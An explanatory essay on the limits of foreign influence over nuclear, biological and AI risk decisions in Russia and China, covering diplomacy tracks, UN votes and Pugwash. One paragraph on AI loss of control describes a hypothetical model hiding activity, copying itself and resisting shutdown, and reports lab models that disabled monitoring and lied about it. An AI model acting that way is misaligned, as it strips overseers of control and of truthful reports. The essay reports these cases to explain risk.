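# The Limits of Outside Influence on Catastrophic Technology Risk in Russia and China

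## What it means to influence technology risk from outside

Russia and China have nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and China is one of the two countries that build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A bad decision about any of these in either country could cause harm far beyond its borders. Foreign governments, charitable funders and researchers therefore try to influence such decisions, but they disagree about how much they can achieve.

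Catastrophic technology risk is the chance that a technology causes deaths or disruption on a global scale, through war, accident, misuse or loss of control. Definitions vary a little. The one Congress wrote into the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* in 2022 covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", with a separate term, existential risk, for human extinction. Chinese experts use similar language about AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a World Internet Conference report with two co-leads in Beijing and one in Cambridge, describes catastrophic risks as widespread, hard to reverse and possibly a threat to humanity's long-term survival. The two sides therefore share some vocabulary, but it does not yet extend to the armed forces. The same report calls military AI an important subject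 but leaves it out. However, much of the danger lies in security technology, meaning technology that a state treats as a matter of national security, such as nuclear forces, military AI and biodefence.

### Four routes to a catastrophe

The best-studied route runs from a large nuclear war to hunger in countries that took no part in it. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes the sequence. Heat and blast set cities alight, and separate fires can merge into firestorms whose rising air lifts soot into the stratosphere. Particles that would leave the lower atmosphere within weeks can stay there for years. They block sunlight, the land cools, rainfall shifts and harvests shrink. Every step adds uncertainty, and how much of a modern city would burn and how high the smoke would rise are both poorly known. Scientists still disagree about the size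 of the effect, as Ross reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025). Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for philanthropists, even calls the science "shoddy". Despite these doubts, the guide's main conclusion holds that the damage from a nuclear war grows faster than the size of the war, so wars between the largest arsenals matter most.

Military AI could help start a nuclear war. Every nuclear-armed state has a nuclear command and control system, made up of the people, procedures and equipment that warn of an attack and that decide on, order or prevent nuclear use. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, treated the report as a false alarm. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear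 Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cite the incident as an example of what immature systems can do. They also worry about automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output uncritically. An officer with that habit and only a few minutes to decide may not doubt a high-confidence AI warning the way Petrov doubted his. Developers also have very few real nuclear crises from which to train such systems.

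With frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, the main worry is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give three conditions for it. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. For example, a company might train a model on a goal that only roughly matches what its engineers want, then let it manage cloud computers with little supervision. The model might hide some of its activity, copy itself to other servers and keep running after the engineers try to shut it down. Parts of this scenario have occurred in laboratories, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated monitoring and then gave false accounts of what they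 had done. Some experts think loss of control could plausibly end in human extinction. Others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

Biological research has probably already caused one global outbreak. The H1N1 influenza virus, which had vanished from humans in 1957, reappeared in northeast China in May 1977 and soon afterwards in the eastern Soviet Union, then spread around the world. Its genes nearly matched those of strains from about 1950, which suggests that it had been kept frozen in the meantime. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) treats an accidental laboratory release as established. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* gives a laboratory accident or an escape from a live-vaccine trial as the most likely origin.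 This second account fits the evidence better, because the genes point to storage but cannot show how the virus got out. The 1977 strain caused mostly mild illness in the young people who caught it, so a catastrophe would require a similar escape of a deadlier virus.

Russia and China matter for different reasons. Russia and the United States together hold about 83 per cent of the world's usable nuclear warheads, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), and Russia also inherited what remained of the Soviet biological weapons programme. China has far fewer warheads, about 620, though its arsenal is growing faster than any other. Unlike Russia, China is at the frontier of AI, and *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) names it and the United States as the two countries building the most advanced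 systems. Chinese companies also release models that anyone can download, so weak safeguards in China create risks elsewhere. The Tech Policy Press commentary *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* gives the example of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that refuses requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models do.

### Why rivals distrust advice

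Many of the outsiders who want to influence Russia and China come from states that those governments regard as opponents. They therefore have to contend with the security dilemma, a spiral in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind. SIPRI notes that as China deploys new nuclear missiles, nuclear advocates in the United States push to put more warheads on existing American launchers. That gives Chinese planners a reason to build more. AI can feed the same spiral. Su and colleagues describe Chinese and Russian worries that better American tracking of mobile missile launchers will threaten their ability to strike back after an attack, so improved American surveillance looks to them like preparation for a first strike.

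Advice from outsiders also arouses suspicion. A foreigner who urges a Chinese laboratory to slow down may be worried about safety or may want a competitor to lose time, and the laboratory's managers cannot easily tell which. According to Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, competition also drives governments to build secretive bureaucracies, which makes them harder to reach. The report identifies tractability, or whether anyone can do much about the problem, as its biggest concern.

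Diplomats classify contacts between countries by who takes part. Track 1 means official talks between governments, such as the intergovernmental dialogue on AI that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the agreement, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. Track 1.5 mixes officials with private experts. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, from the US nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives the example of a China–US dialogue on nuclear forces that ran from 2004 to 2019 and included serving and retired officials and officers, as well as think-tank staff. Track 2 involves only private experts and former officials, as in the meetings NTI has held with Russian and American specialists on cyber threats to nuclear weapons.

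NTI argues that the unofficial tracks can continue when governments have stopped talking, and that ideas from them can pass into official negotiations. NTI runs such meetings, so it is not neutral. Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) quotes George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, as being "somewhat leery" of them. Shultz did not doubt most participants' motives but feared that they would confuse other governments about where the United States stood.

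### The four levers

Outsiders can try persuasion, bargaining, practical help or pressure. Persuasion means giving decision-makers reasons or evidence that change what they believe. Because it requires no concessions from anyone, outsiders can easily try it, but decision-makers can also easily ignore it.

Bargaining means offering something in return. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has proposed that China accept some constraints on its AI development while the United States accepts "modest constraints" on its own. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* disputes this proposal. A bargain is easier where interests already overlap. Neither government wants terrorists to have powerful AI models, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the new AI talks would look for ways to keep such models away from non-state actors,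 as Semafor reported.

Practical help (money, equipment or know-how) makes the safer choice easier to carry out. Sheehan suggests that American and Chinese specialists share methods of testing AI models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading an operator's control. But a method for finding an ability can be close to a method for building it. Sheehan's rule of thumb is to weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability, so a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary.

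Pressure means penalising a policy or withholding what it needs, usually through sanctions and controls on chip exports. SIPRI judges that Western sanctions seem to have affected Russia's nuclear modernisation, but it also cites the competing demands of the war in Ukraine, and the two effects are hard to separate.

One means of influence can interfere with another, and Sheehan's argument suggests that bargaining can undermine persuasion. Sheehan warns against trading looser chip controls for Chinese promises on safety, because officials who take up safety work only as a concession will do it half-heartedly.

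### The chain of influence

Outside influence is a change in a state's decision that would not have happened without foreign governments, experts or funders. A meeting is not influence, and neither is a change of policy that was coming anyway. To lower the chance of a catastrophe, an attempt has to get through five links:

1. Reach someone who matters.
2. Change that person's view.
3. Change a decision.
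4. See the decision carried out.
5. Lower the risk.

The official US–China talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 show how uncertain each link can be. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that foreign ministry officials led the Chinese delegation rather than technical experts, and that the talks made no meaningful progress. The choice of who led the delegation is one form of the expertise-authority gap, the separation between those who understand a technology and those with the power to decide about it. The newsletter aisafetychina credits the talks with producing an agreement later that year that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. The timing is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove it, because both governments may already have held this view.

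The later links are no stronger. States have not yet specified which actions in a nuclear decision humans must perform, as Su and colleagues point out, so officers have little to carry out. And a human who approves whatever the computer recommends satisfies the wording of the agreement but leaves much of the danger in place. The AI talks agreed in 2026 could also stall at the fourth link. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that an endorsement by two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models and authorise follow-up.

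In an invented case, a retired Swedish radar engineer meets a Chinese colonel who advises on missile warning at a track 1.5 meeting. Over two years, the engineer persuades the colonel that operators should see the raw sensor readings beside the computer's assessment. The colonel writes a memo, and the high command orders the new display for every warning station. These three steps succeed, but the extra screen slows the drills that station commanders' promotions depend on, so the crews leave it switched off. The engineer will never see inside a station and goes home believing that the project worked.

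If the raw readings were as misleading as the verdict, the risk would have stayed the same even if the crews had kept the screen on. And if the high command had decided on the new display before the memo arrived, the stations might have become safer without any outside influence.

The chain has five links, and their probabilities multiply. If each link has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held, the whole chain has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If each has a 50% chance, the whole chain has about a 3% chance. Nobody has measured the real figures, but the multiplication explains why people who differ only moderately about each link end up far apart on the whole chain.

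A government can limit what another state is able to build by withholding chips or machine tools, without having to change anyone's mind. Withholding them still may not reduce the risk, because a slower weapons programme is not automatically safer and the security dilemma gives the target state a reason to respond with something more dangerous.

### Where the views part

People who study these efforts disagree about where they are likely to fail. Some think outsiders can change very little, because small, closed circles make these decisions for reasons of national security and political survival. Others think scientists and former officials can carry ideas to the people who advise those circles, even when governments are barely speaking. Supporters of bargains and practical help argue that governments change course when a deal or a useful tool serves their interests. Others expect more from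 penalising governments and withholding technology than from trying to persuade them.

Part of the dispute is about facts: who actually decides in Moscow and Beijing, how much foreigners can know about it, whether foreign influence caused a given policy change, and whether the two governments keep promises that outsiders find hard to check.

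## The case that outsiders can change little

Sceptics about outside influence do not claim that Russia and China ignore the rest of the world. Their claim is that when leaders in Moscow or Beijing decide about nuclear forces, military AI or other security technology, foreigners who advise them or bargain with them rarely get a safer decision than the leaders would have made anyway. (This leaves aside technology denial.) They have four arguments:

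1. A few leaders decide on security technology, and they listen to a small, closed circle. Foreigners rarely meet anyone in that circle. So foreign advice seldom reaches the people who decide.
2. Those leaders judge for themselves which threats their country faces, and they expect a rival to play down the threat it poses. So the advice that does reach them seldom changes their minds.
3. Officials who support a foreign idea risk looking naive or disloyal. So a good idea can lose support at home because of where it came from.
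4. If a promise costs nothing, a government that means to keep it and one that does not can both make it. So a signed statement is poor evidence that anything has changed.

The sceptics conclude that outsiders will rarely make these technologies safer, and that many apparent successes change little. An attempt at influence must overcome all four problems to succeed, so the sceptics' conclusion could still hold if they are wrong about one or two of them.

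### Insulated leaders

China's nuclear build-up shows how little the people foreigners meet may have to do with a decision. Zhao (2024) reports in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy* that senior Chinese experts, some of them military, were arguing that China's existing deterrent was largely credible and needed only modest improvement. Shortly afterward, foreign researchers revealed large new fields of missile silos. Many of the experts still do not understand the military reasons for the build-up, and Zhao concludes that only the highest leadership could have ordered such a break with tradition. Foreigners had spent years in discussion with these experts, who apparently did not know what their own government was planning.

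Sheehan notes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the Chinese officials best placed to discuss AI with Americans often have little power, while powerful officials often lack the experience or inclination to do so.

However, an idea that reaches a small circle of decision-makers needs few supporters, and Soviet scientists did sometimes bring such ideas to top leaders. The circle's insulation probably makes outsiders succeed less often, but it could increase their effect when they do.

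### Leaders' own reading of threat

Zhao's account supports the argument from threat perception even more strongly. China did not expand its nuclear forces much after Ronald Reagan announced a missile defence programme in 1983, or after George W. Bush left the treaty limiting such defences in 2002. American defences have mostly improved gradually since then, so Zhao doubts that they are the main reason for China's sudden build-up. The better explanation is political. Xi Jinping expected relations with the United States to get worse, came to see the United States as a threat to China's existence, and believes that a bigger arsenal will change how Washington treats China. A foreign engineer could therefore prove that China's missiles would survive a first strike without giving Xi a reason to stop building.

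But this account also shows foreign governments having an effect. According to Zhao, worsening relations with Washington sped up the build-up, and that is outside influence too, even if it makes the world more dangerous. The sceptics therefore need to make the narrower claim that outsiders can easily frighten these leaders but can hardly reassure them. That is plausible, because leaders can find a new missile base in satellite images but cannot observe an intention not to use it.

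### The cost of a foreign label

There is less evidence for the argument that foreign involvement taints a cause, and one Chinese case partly contradicts it. In 2024 the United States was preparing the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. Sheehan reports that foreign contacts told China it would need such an institute before it could be considered for an invitation. Chinese specialists who cared about safety then pressed their government to create one. Parts of the bureaucracy competed for control of it, and the government eventually chose an association of existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it launched in Paris in 2025.

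Its foreign origin did not prevent the idea from being adopted, and the fear of exclusion seems to have helped. Yet Sheehan finds it unclear whether the association has any power beyond that of its members, so a sceptic can say that foreigners obtained little more than a name. The case also concerns civilian AI, where being seen as foreign probably harms an idea less than it would in a missile force.

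### Promises that cost nothing

A small calculation illustrates the argument from cheap talk. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a government sincerely intends to restrain a weapons programme. If signing a declaration requires no sacrifice, a sincere government and an insincere one might each be 90% likely to sign. Outsiders then learn nothing from the signature, and the chance of sincerity stays at 30%.

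Now suppose that signing means admitting foreign inspectors, so an insincere government would sign only 20% of the time. The chance that a government is sincere and signs is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the chance that it is insincere and signs is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. A signature now raises the chance of sincerity to 0.27 ÷ 0.41, or about 66%. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely a sincere government is to sign than an insincere one, even if the wording of the promise is identical in both cases.

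### Why domestic action may matter more

Sheehan comes close to the sceptics' conclusion but does not give up on contact. Sheehan believes that, at least for now, the most important steps on AI safety will be those the United States and China each take at home, not agreements between them. The two governments might coordinate lightly, but Sheehan thinks they are unlikely to reason, "We do X because you've promised to do it too." If that is right, a campaigner who wants safer Chinese models should care more about what Chinese regulators already want than about the text of a treaty.

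Sheehan still wants the two countries to talk, so that they can share testing methods and tell each other about new risks and their responses to them.

Both kinds of exchange avoid much of the cheap-talk problem. If American testers report that a certain type of model can evade its operators, Chinese testers can run the experiment themselves without having to trust the Americans' motives. They could not check a promise about future conduct this way. The regulator can also adopt the test as its own, which makes its foreign origin less of a drawback. Sheehan offers all this as informed opinion, and warns that outsiders find the internal politics of Chinese AI policy very hard to understand.

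### The nuclear talks that stalled

In November 2021 Joe Biden and Xi held their first summit as presidents, by video, and discussed nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said they had agreed to "look to begin to carry forward discussion on strategic stability". Experts in both countries saw reducing the risk of nuclear war as the two countries' most obvious common interest.

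Nearly three years later, Zhao found little sign of progress in official talks, and unofficial ones had become rarer and less substantial. Chinese officials responded to American requests by saying, increasingly clearly, that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues. The two countries held a round of arms control consultations in November 2023, but in July 2024 China's foreign ministry announced that it had suspended them because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

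The phrase "strategic stability" was part of the trouble, because the two presidents may have meant different things by it when they agreed to discuss it. In Western usage, which many Chinese nuclear experts share, it means that each side could still retaliate after a first strike, so neither has much reason to build up its arsenal or strike first. Chinese political leaders use it to describe the health of the whole relationship. Zhao explains that, for them, stability requires Washington to accept the legitimacy of China's political system and respect what Beijing calls its core interests.

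The Chinese answer also makes sense from China's point of view, so better arguments from foreigners might not have changed it. If Xi thinks a larger arsenal will push Washington into a stable relationship, limiting the arsenal first would give up that leverage before it had worked. And a leader who suspects the United States of looking for a fight may not want crises to become safer, because the stronger side could then start more of them.

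This record supports the argument from threat perception, but it does not show how much outsiders could have achieved with a different offer. Chinese officials named a condition. They may have meant it, in which case better relations would make talks possible, or they may have been refusing politely and would have named another condition later. The AI dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to start in May 2026 came out of a summit between them, which slightly supports the more hopeful reading, but it is weak evidence about nuclear weapons, where China has more to hide.

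Chinese leaders wanted political acceptance and did not believe they had it, so from Beijing the stalled talks can also look like an American refusal. Sceptics draw much of their best material from Zhao's account, but Zhao does not share their conclusion and recommends that both governments discuss principles of behaviour and sponsor joint studies by their experts.

### The summit in Spain

Military AI is a second test, and it involves more countries. Since 2023 governments have met at three summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series the Netherlands started. Each summit produced an unenforceable document made up mostly of common-sense commitments, such as using AI in compliance with humanitarian law. About 60 countries endorsed each of the first two documents. Only 35 endorsed the third, at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, and Horowitz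 and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that neither the United States nor China was among them. Both also sent much smaller delegations than in 2024.

Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, counts 85 participating countries and adds Russia and Israel to those that declined. According to Hiebert, China endorsed the 2023 document but not the 2024 one, while the United States endorsed the 2024 document and then declined in Spain. So both governments had endorsed such a text within the previous three years.

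### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on three resolutions about military AI. One demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Another encouraged work towards future negotiations on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. The third arranged informal discussions in Geneva on military AI in general.

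| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command and control | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | Against | In favour or not voting |

The vote totals and the names of the opponents come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The Assembly's records for *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) give the same totals. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, reports China's abstention on the nuclear text. For the vote on military AI in general, the UN names every country that opposed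 or abstained. China is not among them, so it either voted in favour or was one of the 16 members, out of 193, that did not vote.

Well over a hundred governments made modest requests and Russia refused each time, which is strong evidence for sceptics about Russia. A Russian diplomat told a UN debate in 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control and that, for Russia, "the priorities are somewhat different". *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Russian representative adamantly opposed any binding measures at the Geneva discussions in June 2026.

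The United States did not attend those discussions at all.

### Washington refused too

The main objection to drawing lessons about Russia and China from this record is based on American conduct. The United States voted with Russia on all three resolutions. In September 2026 the two countries forced negotiators to drop safeguards from a draft framework on autonomous weapons, including a requirement for humans to review targets chosen by AI, according to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

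Two months later, talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. Activists blamed both Russia and the United States, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The talks ran by consensus, so one determined opponent could weaken the result.

American diplomats gave a clear example of rejecting a proposal as foreign interference when they opposed a resolution on military AI that only set up a discussion. In the United States' *Explanation of vote*, they promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and called such efforts a violation of national sovereignty.

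The objection is right about outcomes. All nine nuclear-armed states voted against the nuclear resolution or abstained. Britain and France voted against it while China only abstained, so owning nuclear weapons predicts these votes much better than having an authoritarian government does. A sceptic could reply that small circles also make nuclear decisions in London and Paris. That may be true, but the argument from insulation would then be about nuclear weapons rather than about Russia and China.

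If votes measured openness to outside influence, China would rank as more open than the United States. It opposed none of the three resolutions. In February 2026 it also joined Russia and 115 other countries in approving a UN scientific panel on AI, which only the United States and Paraguay voted against, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

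Votes are a poor measure of openness, though. About a year after Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China voted for a resolution demanding it. They may not have objected to the principle. RSIS reports that the United States, Britain and France complained that the text left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command systems, that China's reasoning was similar, and that Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter among themselves first.

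The refusals also weaken the sceptics' argument that declarations are only talk. If signing a declaration had no consequences, the easy course would be to sign it and forget it. RSIS infers that the nuclear-armed states that voted no were guarding against the expectations that even a non-binding text can create.

Even so, the objection does not show that Washington is as hard to move as Moscow or Beijing. The United States voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*), then changed sides after an election brought in a new administration. Domestic politics drove the change, as Sheehan would expect, but foreigners could follow it, argue with its supporters in public and hope for a different result at the next election. China changed its position on the REAIM documents between 2023 and 2024 under the same leader,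 and outsiders have far fewer ways to find out why or to help the people who disagreed.

Both records also consist of public requests between governments, where influence would be hardest to admit. If officials suffer for supporting foreign ideas, those who adopt one have good reason to present it as their own, and the foreign influence would not appear in a summit declaration or a UN vote.

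## The case that expert contact reaches closed governments

Officials who prefer to hide foreign influence may still leave evidence of it in their files. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American political scientist Matthew Evangelista gained access to the Moscow archives of the Communist Party's Central Committee, the Foreign Ministry and the Academy of Sciences, as Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues recount in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (2019). Much of the evidence that foreign scientists changed a closed state's security policy comes from his research in those archives.

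In the 1970s, theorists assumed that private groups working across borders would have influence mostly in democracies, and mostly on subjects other than security. In *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* (1995), Evangelista points out that by this reasoning, Soviet security policy should have been among the policies foreign scientists were least likely to affect.

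### The paradox of state strength

Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, explains why the theorists were wrong. A centralised state is hard for outsiders to enter, but an idea that wins over its leader can then defeat almost any opponent inside the government. The process has four steps:

1. A foreign expert persuades a local one. The state allows few of its citizens to meet foreigners, so the ones who do tend to be people it trusts.
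2. The local expert takes the idea to the leader or to someone close to the leader. Because the state punishes dissent, few rival advisers are competing for attention.
3. The leader sees a use for the idea, often for reasons that have little to do with the foreigner's.
4. The leader orders the change, and ministries and generals who dislike it obey.

When the Soviet system loosened after 1989, foreign groups could promote their policies much more freely, but Evangelista found that they became less effective at getting those policies carried out. Eduard Shevardnadze, the former Soviet foreign minister, observed that people carry out a directive only if shared interests, or obedience and fear, tie them to the centre.

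Better access can come with less influence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of persuading the leader of a closed state, and the leader's order has an 80% chance of being obeyed. The overall chance of success is 8%. If the state opens up, the chance of persuading the leader might rise to 40% while the chance of the order being obeyed falls to 10%, which would halve the overall chance to 4%.

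The same process can also make a state more dangerous, because a hawk can win over the leader too. Xi Jinping's nuclear build-up, which went well beyond what senior Chinese experts were recommending, fits this pattern well. Evangelista's theory therefore predicts that closed states can change course sharply, but not that the new course will be safer.

### How Pugwash began

Most of the evidence concerns the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists published a manifesto against the nuclear arms race. In 1957 the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Rani writes in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study for people who fund such work, that Soviet and American scientists had almost nowhere else to discuss nuclear policy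 at the time. The conferences continued, and in 1995 they shared the Nobel Peace Prize with their co-founder Joseph Rotblat.

Pugwash participants came as individuals and spoke mostly off the record, but their governments monitored them closely. In January 1960 Rotblat wrote to Moscow to propose a special meeting on the technical disputes in the official test-ban talks. The president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences then asked the Central Committee for permission to send a delegation, and in February the question went to the party's Secretariat. The US State Department also interfered, barring some government advisers in the early 1960s from pursuing separate talks with Soviet scientists under Pugwash auspices.

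### The black boxes

Those official talks had stalled over how to detect secret nuclear tests. An underground explosion can be mistaken for an earthquake because both shake the ground. Government-appointed experts met in Geneva in 1958 to study ways of detecting tests, according to the National Security Archive, but expert contact alone did not produce agreement. By 1959, American and Soviet experts were disputing each other's seismic data, theories and instruments, according to Physics Today.

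The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviet side objected. Pugwash participants suggested using "black boxes", seismic detectors that would do some of the inspectors' work. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* reports that Jerome Wiesner, John F. Kennedy's science adviser, and Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, credited Pugwash with a breakthrough.

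The two governments never used the boxes and failed to agree on inspections. Brac (1984), in *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties*, puts the final Soviet offer at three inspections a year and the final American demand at seven. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 therefore left underground testing legal.

So the black boxes addressed a problem that the treaty ended up avoiding. They may still have mattered by keeping a deadlocked negotiation going, as Founders Pledge believes. But the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also given Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev a strong reason to want an agreement. Brac adds that factions opposed to compromise held back both men, so even a Soviet leader could not always override opponents at home.

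### How the case against missile defence reached Moscow

Pugwash has a better claim to have influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. In the early 1960s, some American scientists came to think that anti-ballistic missiles, which destroy incoming nuclear missiles, would make war more likely.

Suppose two rivals have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 800 of the other's. The 200 survivors could still wreck the attacker's cities, so neither side attacks. Now suppose both sides have 200 interceptors that never miss. They can't stop a full attack, but they can stop the 200 surviving missiles. Whichever side fires first now escapes retaliation, so in a crisis each has a reason to strike before the other does. Either side can restore its ability to retaliate by building more missiles, which speeds up the arms race.

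This argument was unfamiliar to many Soviet scientists. Their armed forces still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, and defending a country against missiles seems sensible. In *Arms Control Physics*, von Hippel recalls that American scientists argued against missile defence in conversations with Soviet colleagues in 1964. Rani reports that the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical that January and more sympathetic by the end of the year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who met the delegation head before and after those meetings credited them with the change.

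Much of the persuading happened outside the main Pugwash conferences. A smaller US–Soviet study group grew out of a proposal at the 1960 Pugwash meeting in Moscow, and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side from 1962 to 1975. *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig 1996) argues that scientists needed a smaller, more effective forum like this one to have political influence.

The scientists' argument could reach the leadership in several ways. Some Pugwash participants, or their superiors in the Academy, had personal ties to Leonid Brezhnev's circle. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence while a Soviet military official opposed them, and political leaders noticed the disagreement. Government officials attended a meeting of the study group that December. Evangelista also suggests that a KGB agent in the delegation could have reported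 directly to the top. Surveillance meant to control the scientists may therefore have helped their ideas reach the leadership.

In 1972 Leonid Brezhnev and Richard Nixon signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two missile-defence sites. A 1974 amendment reduced the limit to one each.

### How much credit the scientists deserve

Rani finds strong evidence that Pugwash changed Soviet scientists' minds but only weak evidence that the scientists persuaded their government. Soviet leaders did use the American argument in public and in private talks with Americans. But they could have learned it from American officials, or adopted the language to make negotiation easier. Almost no records survive of a scientist making the argument to a leader in person.

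Alternatively, Soviet leaders may have decided that missile defence would not work, so they lost little by giving it up and gained the arms control agreement they wanted. Rani thinks this explanation is about as likely as Evangelista's, in which the leaders still had some faith in the technology and the scientists' warnings were decisive. On that estimate, there is a roughly even chance that expert contact made the difference in its best-documented success. Rani still calls the case a "proof of concept", which is fair if it means only that such contact can plausibly matter a great deal, since even odds are too weak to show that it did.

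The sources also have weaknesses. Rani relies mainly on Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), so the two studies are not independent. Evangelista found one document particularly valuable, a 1972 report by the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, who was trying to justify continued government support and so had every reason to make the group's influence look large.

Even if the scientists' influence was decisive, the treaty may not have directly made the world much safer. Neither country was then planning a defence that could stop a full attack, and the Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972. Rani thinks the main benefit was better relations and easier negotiations later.

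Others who have studied Pugwash differ on how much influence it had. Kubbig concludes that American scientists radically changed the Soviet leadership's position on missile defence. Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025) describes the conferences as widely credited with laying the foundations for several treaties. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, found the case for their influence fairly strong but had read only a survey of the literature. Christiansen and Simonen (2025) give the least favourable judgement, mentioning the organisation's "modest impact on world politics" in *Pugwash in the 21st Century*.

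### Gorbachev's reformers

Evangelista also credits expert contact with considerable success in the 1980s, on nuclear testing and missile defence. Soviet secrecy was so tight that moderates inside the system lacked basic figures on the balance of American and Soviet forces, and advisers who wanted to argue for restraint had to get them from Western colleagues. Those colleagues were supplying evidence for arguments the moderates already wanted to make, which is easier than converting an opponent.

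When Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and allowed more open debate, the reformers kept using these contacts. Two of his advisers, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov and the foreign policy specialist Georgy Arbatov, had attended Pugwash conferences. Velikhov also took part in a joint project with American scientists on verifying a test ban, which participants describe in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*. Gorbachev later told Joseph Rotblat, the co-founder of Pugwash, that its scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. His testimony is valuable, although he was unlikely to play down Pugwash's role when speaking to Rotblat.

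The rival explanation is that Ronald Reagan's military spending forced the Soviet Union to give way. Abrams (2001), in a review of *Unarmed Forces*, dismisses this as conservative mythology and gives the scientists and other campaigners part of the credit for Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing in 1985. But the two explanations are compatible. A strained economy could have given Gorbachev a reason to seek a way out of the arms race, while the scientists helped to supply one. In that case, a leader who felt no such pressure might have ignored their ideas.

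### Seven ways that unofficial dialogue might work

Founders Pledge, which has funded several dialogues with Chinese and Russian experts, sets out seven ways in which such meetings could reduce risk:

1. Each side learns more about what the other can do and what it intends. Even the seating and the order of speakers can show whose opinion counts.
2. Experts solve technical problems that diplomats lack the time or knowledge to solve.
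3. Regular participants become a pool of specialists whom governments can consult or hire.
4. Participants help official talks along, for example by floating an idea that would embarrass a diplomat if the other side refused it.
5. Discussion continues when an election or a quarrel interrupts official contact.
6. Participants draw leaders' attention to a danger that busy officials have overlooked.
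7. In a crisis, people who already know each other can pass messages.

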